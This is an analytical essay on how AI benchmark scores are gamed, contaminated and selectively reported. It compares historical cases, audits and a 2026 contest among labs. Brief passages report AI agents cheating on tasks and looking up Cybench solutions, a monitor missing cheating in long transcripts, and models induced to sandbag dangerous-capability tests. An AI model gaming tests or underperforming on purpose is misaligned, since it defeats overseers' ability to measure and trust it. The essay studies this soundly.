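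Much of each table came from outside sources. Google took most of its rivals' scores from the rivals themselves or from public leaderboards, and Meta also used outside figures. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI's table repeated a row of four scores from Anthropic's table. Marie does not object to quoting published scores, provided the source is clear and the conditions match. But a company can tune the harness and use the highest effort setting for its own new model, then compare the result with a rival's older score from a weaker set-up.

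A benchmark's set-up can affect scores more than the difference between two models does. Anthropic reported a score of 26.9 per cent for Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench, while Meta reported 50.3 per cent for the same model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic reported 19.6 per cent and Meta 46.7 per cent. Artificial Analysis, whose version gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, measured 60 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in both companies' tables, but comparing Anthropic's score for Opus 5 with Meta's score for GPT-5.6 Sol would reverse the order.

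Companies also choose which results to put first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opens with scores of 98 per cent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 per cent on ExploitBench. Artificial Analysis found that the same model scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA, its test of office work adapted from OpenAI's own dataset.

This reporting is often selective, but it's harder to call it cheating. Each company may have run its own model honestly, and Google and Meta explained where the other numbers came from. The Llama 4 launch was more misleading, because Meta advertised the score of a model that the public couldn't download.

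### How far private tests can help

Independent testing removes some of these differences, and private questions make it harder to train for the test. Artificial Analysis raised the share of its index that is based on private questions or answers from about 20 per cent in August to 60 per cent in October. It still works closely with the companies it ranks, and helped Anthropic test Fable 5.1 before its release, for example.

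*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to explore how private tests might affect a whole market. The simulation includes six AI companies, a tester, a regulator, the media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each month, the companies decide how to divide their budgets between research, safety and products. Each company's published score is its best so far. Customers can see the scores, but their satisfaction depends on the models' true abilities.

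The researchers ran the simulation with 13 public tests and then with private versions. The gap between scores and customer satisfaction shrank on 10 tests but widened on three, including tests of medical and legal reasoning.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the companies have trained models that score 80 on reasoning and 50 on knowledge. A public medical test gives knowledge a weight of 65 per cent and reasoning 35 per cent:

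0.65 × 50 + 0.35 × 80 = 60.5

The private version contains slightly different questions, which happen to depend equally on knowledge and reasoning:

0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 80 = 65

The score rises by 4.5 points without any benefit to doctors who need medical knowledge. Keeping questions private prevents memorisation, but it can also shift credit towards skills that companies have already improved to score well on other benchmarks.

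Dave and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to test on real markets. They chose the test weights and customer needs themselves, and those choices partly determined which tests widened the gap. In a simulated market that began with a different set of tests, the medical and legal tests never had this problem. The simulation includes only six companies, and none can enter or leave. It can't show whether the Artificial Analysis index has become more or less accurate.

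### Steady progress at Google and a delay at Anthropic

A company can release models more often without improving them faster. If its models improve by 24 points a year, it can release one every three months with a gain of 6 points, or one every month with a gain of 2. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and investment.

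Google's public scores seem to have risen less steadily. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) puts Argon 23 points above Google's previous large model, from more than seven months earlier, a gain of about 3 points a month. Google then gained about 10 more points in seven weeks, although on a different version of the index. Its staff have also explained the gains differently. When Gemini 3.8 Flash came out, the DeepMind researcher Shunyu Yao called it "one giant leap for RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI). In an interview that The News International reported on in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, also called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

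Anthropic's decisions that month are harder to reconcile with a simple race. While Fable 5.2 held first place, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

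The release pause is more striking than the training delay, because a model the public can't use brings in little revenue and may not appear on a leaderboard. The six-week delay may be less of a setback than its length suggests. Smaller research projects are continuing, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

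Both decisions show that competition does not always force a company to go faster. They fit Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formula fairly well, since a team with a larger lead can take more care, and Anthropic was about 3 points ahead of its nearest rival on the public index when it slowed down. If a rival overtakes Fable 5.2 during the pause, Anthropic's response will be a much stricter test of whether it is willing to fall behind.

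## What the cases share: speed, racing and the rate of gaming

A point of benchmark score was worth far more to an AI company in late 2026 than to a speech laboratory in 1987. The tests had changed too, and so had the ways of gaming them:

| Case | What it measured | Who held the test | How often teams could try | Value of a high rank | Evidence of speed | Form of gaming or distortion | Measured size |
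|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA speech | Word error rate | A government laboratory, which hid the official recordings | About twice a year | Research grants | Funding resumed after about 11 years | None on record | – |
| ImageNet and Kaggle | Error rate or accuracy | The organisers, though ImageNet's validation answers were public | Two ImageNet submissions a week, but no limit on validation photographs | Prestige | Most ImageNet entrants adopted neural networks within a year | Extra submissions, overfitting | About 0.2 points from picking the luckiest of 200 submissions; usually under 1 point on Kaggle |
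| School arithmetic | Share of problems solved | Anyone | No limit | Publicity for a new model | Not measured | Contamination, practice | Drops of up to 8 points on new problems, but almost none for leading models |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors' votes | The site's organisers | As many private variants as the site had room for | Publicity | Not measured | Publishing only the best variant | About 13 rating points from luck with 27 variants |
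| SWE-bench | Share of bugs fixed | Anyone | No limit | Customers, publicity | Scores on private code more than doubled | Remembered or copied fixes | Perhaps 6 points for GPT-5.2 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Training time | Anyone | No limit | Credit from other researchers | The record fell from 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds | Untimed preparation | About 4 seconds of a 3-minute record |
| AI agents on Cybench | Puzzles solved | Anyone, since solutions were on the web | Once per puzzle under each set of instructions | A figure for companies' safety reports | Not measured | Looking up solutions | 37.1 per cent of passes when nobody had banned it |
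| Contest of 2026 | Weighted average of nine tests | Artificial Analysis, with 60 per cent of the index private | Once or more per new model | Customers, publicity | More frequent releases, but steady progress on Google's internal measure | Favourable set-ups | Up to 27 points between two companies' scores for one model |

### Speed and racing

Only the speedrun measures speed directly. Its record fell about 400-fold, but METR traced most of the early gains to already-published ideas. Similarly, hidden Markov models and neural networks existed before they won public contests, in DARPA's programme and ImageNet respectively, and most of the field adopted each within a year or two of its win. The cases are therefore better evidence that benchmarks spread good ideas quickly than that they produce new ones.

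That benefit depends on winners explaining their methods. DARPA required it, ImageNet's winners published papers, and speedrun entrants share their code. In 2026, AI companies mostly keep their methods secret, so the contest with the most money probably spreads ideas least well. SWE-bench's rising scores on private code show that models improved, but not how much of the improvement the benchmark caused.

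The evidence of racing is weaker still. Microsoft, Google and Baidu passed one another on ImageNet within about three months, and in 2026 OpenAI replaced one model after seven days. The clearest reports of developers taking less care are about OpenAI shortening its safety tests, and the people who described this blamed competition from rivals' products in general. None of the eight cases includes a documented decision to skip a safety check to top a leaderboard.

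### How often, by kind

Researchers who have tried to measure gaming and related problems have counted different things:

| Kind | Unit | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting from repeated tries | Contests | 3 of 34 Kaggle contests had substantial gaps between public and private scores |
| Contamination or close practice | Models | 9 of 63 did at least 5 points worse on new arithmetic problems |
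| Flawed tasks | Tasks | 25.7 per cent of 34,285 had a major flaw |
| Cheating by AI agents | Runs | 0.3 to 33 per cent, depending on the audit |
| Misreported scores | Developers | 0 of 8 differed significantly from an independent test |
| Selective reporting | – | No known rate |
| Deliberate gaming by developers | – | No known rate |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless because they are percentages of different things. Suppose ten models take a test of 100 tasks, one model has trained on the answers, and 20 tasks are flawed. The contamination rate is 10 per cent of models and the flaw rate is 20 per cent of tasks, so their average, 15 per cent, is not a share of either models or tasks.

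Even within one row, the answer depends on the method. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites studies that found contamination of more than 90 per cent on some benchmarks. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a test of model behaviour, and most recent models fell below its threshold for high contamination. Both results can be right, because a model can train on a question without remembering it. The second paper also found that Qwen 2.5 had a contamination score of 100 per cent on GSM8K's training questions but only 27 per cent on its test questions, apparently because the developer had deliberately removed the test questions.

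Training on test questions can certainly raise a score. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared three copies of a small Qwen model on six benchmarks:

| Training data | Average score (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.5 |
| 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the six benchmarks | 53.3 |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.2 |

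The leaked questions added 10.8 points, though a great deal of honest training added more.

Comparing scores on public questions with scores on matched private ones, as GSM1k's creators did, doesn't require seeing the training data. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites another such study of 20 models. Some scored up to 16 points higher on the public test, even though the two tests had passed four statistical checks of similarity.

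*MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for using software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Models scored between 0.8 points lower and 9.6 points higher on the public tasks than on the private ones. The gap averaged 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's and 4.8 for Anthropic's. If the public tasks were just easier, we might expect similar gaps for every company. However, the paper does not treat the pattern as evidence of contamination, because the comparison covers few models and one company's models may happen to suit the public tasks better.

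The problem may be growing. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks and found that some could write out complete test questions and answers that were not in their input. It proposes marking every leaked question as wrong. If a model scores 80 out of 100 and 10 of its correct answers were to leaked questions, its adjusted score is 70. This penalty is probably too harsh, since the model might have solved some of the 10 anyway, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on Cybench when instructed not to look up answers.

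The figure for flawed tasks comes from *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), in which an AI agent examined tasks from 168 benchmarks. The share of tasks with a major flaw ranged from 13.2 per cent in mathematics to 42.2 per cent in safety tests, which often need complicated grading.

The agent misses some real problems and reports some false ones. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 2, it found two thirds of the problems that the maintainers had independently decided to fix. Only 58 per cent of its reports matched one of those fixes, although some of the others described real problems that the maintainers had missed. The total of 25.7 per cent is therefore a rough estimate. A flawed task can reward gaming, although the flaw itself isn't gaming. In one case, only a model that remembered pylint's original fix could reliably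 pass.

Measured cheating rates also depend on how carefully people look. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their AI judge tended to miss signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and their average transcript had about 111, so they added a pattern search and human review. An audit that relied on the judge alone would have reported less cheating.

The row on misreported scores is the most reassuring. Epoch AI compared the published scores of eight developers' models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with its own results. The published scores were 0.7 points higher on average, and no single difference was statistically significant. The comparison covers one test and one model per developer, and it could easily have missed an exaggeration of 3 or 4 points. It also can't detect contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers will score higher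 whoever runs the test. Llama 4 Maverick's score passed this check, although Meta had used a different version of the model for its Arena score.

### What nobody has counted

The rate of selective reporting is unknown because outsiders don't see the scores that developers leave out. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) gives an example. The developers of two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, published no GPQA Diamond score, and the public record doesn't show whether they never ran the test or withheld a result they disliked.

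Deliberate gaming by developers is even harder to count, because counting it requires evidence of intent. Baidu's internal review blamed a team leader for the extra ImageNet submissions, and Meta's departing chief AI scientist said that people had "fudged" the Llama 4 results. Outsiders could also check the facts in both cases, using ImageNet's server records and the downloadable model that Meta released. A company that trains on a benchmark's public answers and keeps its data secret leaves no such evidence.

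We can therefore infer little about the true rate of gaming from a short list of known cases. If 100 model launches produced two known cases, developers could have gamed 10 launches and outsiders detected one in five of those, or developers could have gamed 50 and outsiders detected one in 25.

The known cases are also unusual because large or clumsy gaming is easier to notice, and journalists and rivals pay most attention to famous companies. The typical offence is probably smaller than the known ones, even if there are more offences than we know about.

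### Epoch AI's test for gaming

Instead of looking for culprits, researchers can look for the effect of gaming on many models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, asked whether models look more capable on the benchmarks that companies report than on those they don't. They started with a formula that puts models and benchmarks on one scale:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

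C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

The test for gaming worked like this:

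1. The researchers took benchmarks created since 2024, so that the two groups would be of similar difficulty.
2. They put nine into an "optimized-for" group, because at least one of eight major developers had published a score on them. Another ten, with no such scores, formed the comparison group.
3. They estimated each model's capability separately from each group. To keep the two estimates on the same scale, they included one benchmark in both groups, and repeated the analysis with different shared benchmarks.
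4. They then split the benchmarks at random 100 times for each shared benchmark, to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks that companies report. That difference would raise a score from 50 to 53 per cent on a benchmark with α = 1, and equals about two and a half months of progress at 0.55 units a year. It was not statistically significant, because random splits often produced differences as large. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22.

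That doesn't show that gaming is absent. Ho and colleagues don't say how large an effect their test could have detected, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If a difference of 0.12 units gives a p-value of 0.22, the difference would have to be about 0.19 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress, to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold. The true effect would have to be about six to eight months of progress for the test to detect it four times in five.

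The ten most capable models in the dataset were within about 0.2 units of one another. The test could therefore have missed enough gaming to reorder the whole top ten. It also averages over many models, so it could miss heavy gaming by one company if the other companies' results were honest.

The grouping is imperfect as well. A company can train for a benchmark without publishing a score on it, which would make the two groups look more alike. Companies may also report tests of skills they have worked on, which would create a gap without any gaming. Google DeepMind paid for the research and employs two of its authors, and the data include its models. The result is good evidence against a large, industry-wide inflation of scores in 2025, but it can't settle disputes over first place.

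### How many tests a developer would need to train on

In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculate how many tests a developer would have to train on to reach first place on a leaderboard that combines many tests. They treat each test as a voter and each model as a candidate, so training on a test resembles bribing a voter.

When the overall score is a plain average, the best strategy is to pick the tests with the most room for improvement. Suppose a model averages 70 per cent across MMLU's 57 subjects and the leader averages 76. To catch up, the model needs 6 × 57 = 342 more points across all subjects. If it scores 40 in each of its six weakest subjects, training on the answers can raise each score by up to 60 points, so those six are enough to close the gap.

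The researchers compared four ways of combining scores. The *mean win rate* is the share of other models that a model beats on each test, averaged over the tests. *Pairwise majority* requires the winner to do at least as well as each rival on at least half of the tests. They used results for 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests:

| Way of combining scores | MMLU subjects needed by a typical model | BIG-Bench Hard tasks needed by a typical model | Models needing five or fewer on MMLU (per cent) | Models needing five or fewer on BIG-Bench Hard (per cent) |
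|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 16 | 13 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Median | 23 | 12 | 9 | 1.04 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 | 5 | 0.33 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 | 5 | 0.49 |

The mean win rate was the hardest to manipulate because a huge gain on one test can only put a model first on that test. But adding a weak model can change the order of two strong ones, which is the drawback Hardt described. Stanford's HELM project, the source of the MMLU results, chose a plain average for its 2025 leaderboard partly for this reason.

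Gordienko and colleagues also proved that, under the mean win rate, finding the set of tests that requires the least effort is very hard to compute in the worst case. This gives little protection in practice, because ordinary software solved the problem for both of these leaderboards.

These numbers hold only if training on a test raises the model's score on it to 100 per cent and does no harm elsewhere. Real gaming is less effective. If training on a subject's test raised the score by only 10.8 points, the same gain as the contaminated Qwen model, the developer in the MMLU example would need to train on 32 subjects instead of six.

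Much less is needed near the top. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra was about 3 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis' index, which is a weighted average. FrontierCode has a weight of 15 per cent, so a gain of 20 points on it alone would have closed the gap. FrontierCode's private material makes it harder to get such a gain by memorising answers.

### What 110 critical studies found

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 110 publications on the shortcomings of benchmarks from 2014 to 2024. More than half dated from 2023 or later. The reviewers, from the European Commission's research centre, sorted the problems into nine groups:

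- poor collection and documentation of data
- tests that don't measure what they claim to
- neglect of the social setting in which people use AI
- a narrow range of tasks, mostly in English text
- commercial pressure
- gaming and contamination
- tests that become standard through habit and citations
- tests that models quickly outgrow
- risks that nobody has thought to test for

Many of these problems arise without dishonesty. In one study, a model seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays because it had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. When the researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20 per cent.

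The review also shows how little outsiders can check. One study of 24 leading language-model benchmarks found that only four supplied the code to reproduce their results. Another found that developers had reported the overlap between training and test data for only 9 of 30 models.

Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks can't by themselves give policymakers the assurance they want about safety and capability. The evidence supports that conclusion, but it can't show how common each problem is, because the reviewers looked for papers mainly about problems with benchmarks. They started from one well-known critique and followed citations, leaving out most papers that simply used a benchmark, including any in which it worked well.

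### What made gaming more or less likely

Some comparisons between the eight cases are useful, but they can't isolate a single cause, because tests with public answers often also allowed unlimited tries and offered valuable rewards.

Public answers did little harm until models had access to the web. Researchers tested models on ImageNet's public validation photographs for years, and the ranking of models remained reliable. GSM8K, SWE-bench and Cybench were more vulnerable because a language model could learn the answers in training or an agent could look them up.

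Private questions help against both, but they don't keep a test useful forever. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found high saturation in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks, with no clear difference between private and public ones. Only four of the tests were private, so this is weak evidence against keeping questions private. A private test will also become saturated if models can answer its questions without gaming it.

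Unlimited tries matter most when developers learn something useful from each one. Choosing the luckiest of 200 ImageNet submissions gained very little. Arena's private tests could help more, because developers also received visitors' questions to train on.

Large prizes give people a reason to exploit a test's weaknesses. They matter more when scores are close, because a small dishonest gain can then change the ranking. DARPA's speech programme also offered valuable grants, but there is no record of gaming in it. Its official recordings were secret, and each team had to explain its method to rivals who wanted the same money. The speedrun's open code has a similar effect, since anyone can inspect a suspicious record.

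Pressure to improve a metric does more harm the further the metric is from its goal. In the speedrun, most ways of improving the score are also ways of training a model faster. Arena's votes are further from their goal, because a chatbot can win them with headings and emoticons. The simulation by Dave and colleagues shows that scores can mislead customers even when no company has a gaming strategy. A gap between scores and customer satisfaction appears when the tests reward different skills from those customers need, and companies learn that working on the tested skills raises scores faster.

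### A guide for research and a certificate of readiness

People who defend benchmarks and people who attack them often have different uses in mind. In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo argues that researchers need a compass, a score that shows which of two methods is better, while a regulator needs a certificate, a score that shows a system is good enough to use. The same score may work well as a compass and badly as a certificate.

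The consequences of relying on a bad benchmark also differ. A research team that uses one to guide its work may waste a training run, but if a regulator uses one to certify a system, the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision.

ImageNet fits this distinction. The models' scores fell by 11 to 14 points on new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed. Epoch AI compared model rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks in different subjects (0.68) as between those in the same subject (0.79).

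A compass can fail too. Leaving luck aside, a test puts the better of two models first only if

ability of the better model − ability of the other > extra test-specific gain of the other

A model that gains 5 points from contamination will outrank one that is 2 points better, but not one that is 20 points better. Replacing SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE changed the order of the leading coding agents, and giving older and newer language models equal practice removed most of the newer ones' lead. Koyejo allows for such failures and calls ImageNet "a proof of possibility, not a theorem". The cases suggest, more specifically, that a benchmark is a better guide across a wide range of models than among the few competing for first place.

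Scores did worse as certificates in the cases that tested this use. DARPA's sponsors saw a large gap between the official results and performance on their own tasks, and project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. A speedrun record does certify that a particular program reaches the target in a particular time, but it can't certify that the same methods will work in a much larger model. As Koyejo argues, whether a score is a compass or a certificate depends on the decision someone wants to base on it.

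Using a score as a certificate can also give developers a reason to want a low one, for example when a high score on a test of dangerous abilities brings stricter regulation. Eriksson and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers got GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on dangerous tasks while performing normally on harmless ones. A regulator would need to check such a test for scores that are too low as well as too high.
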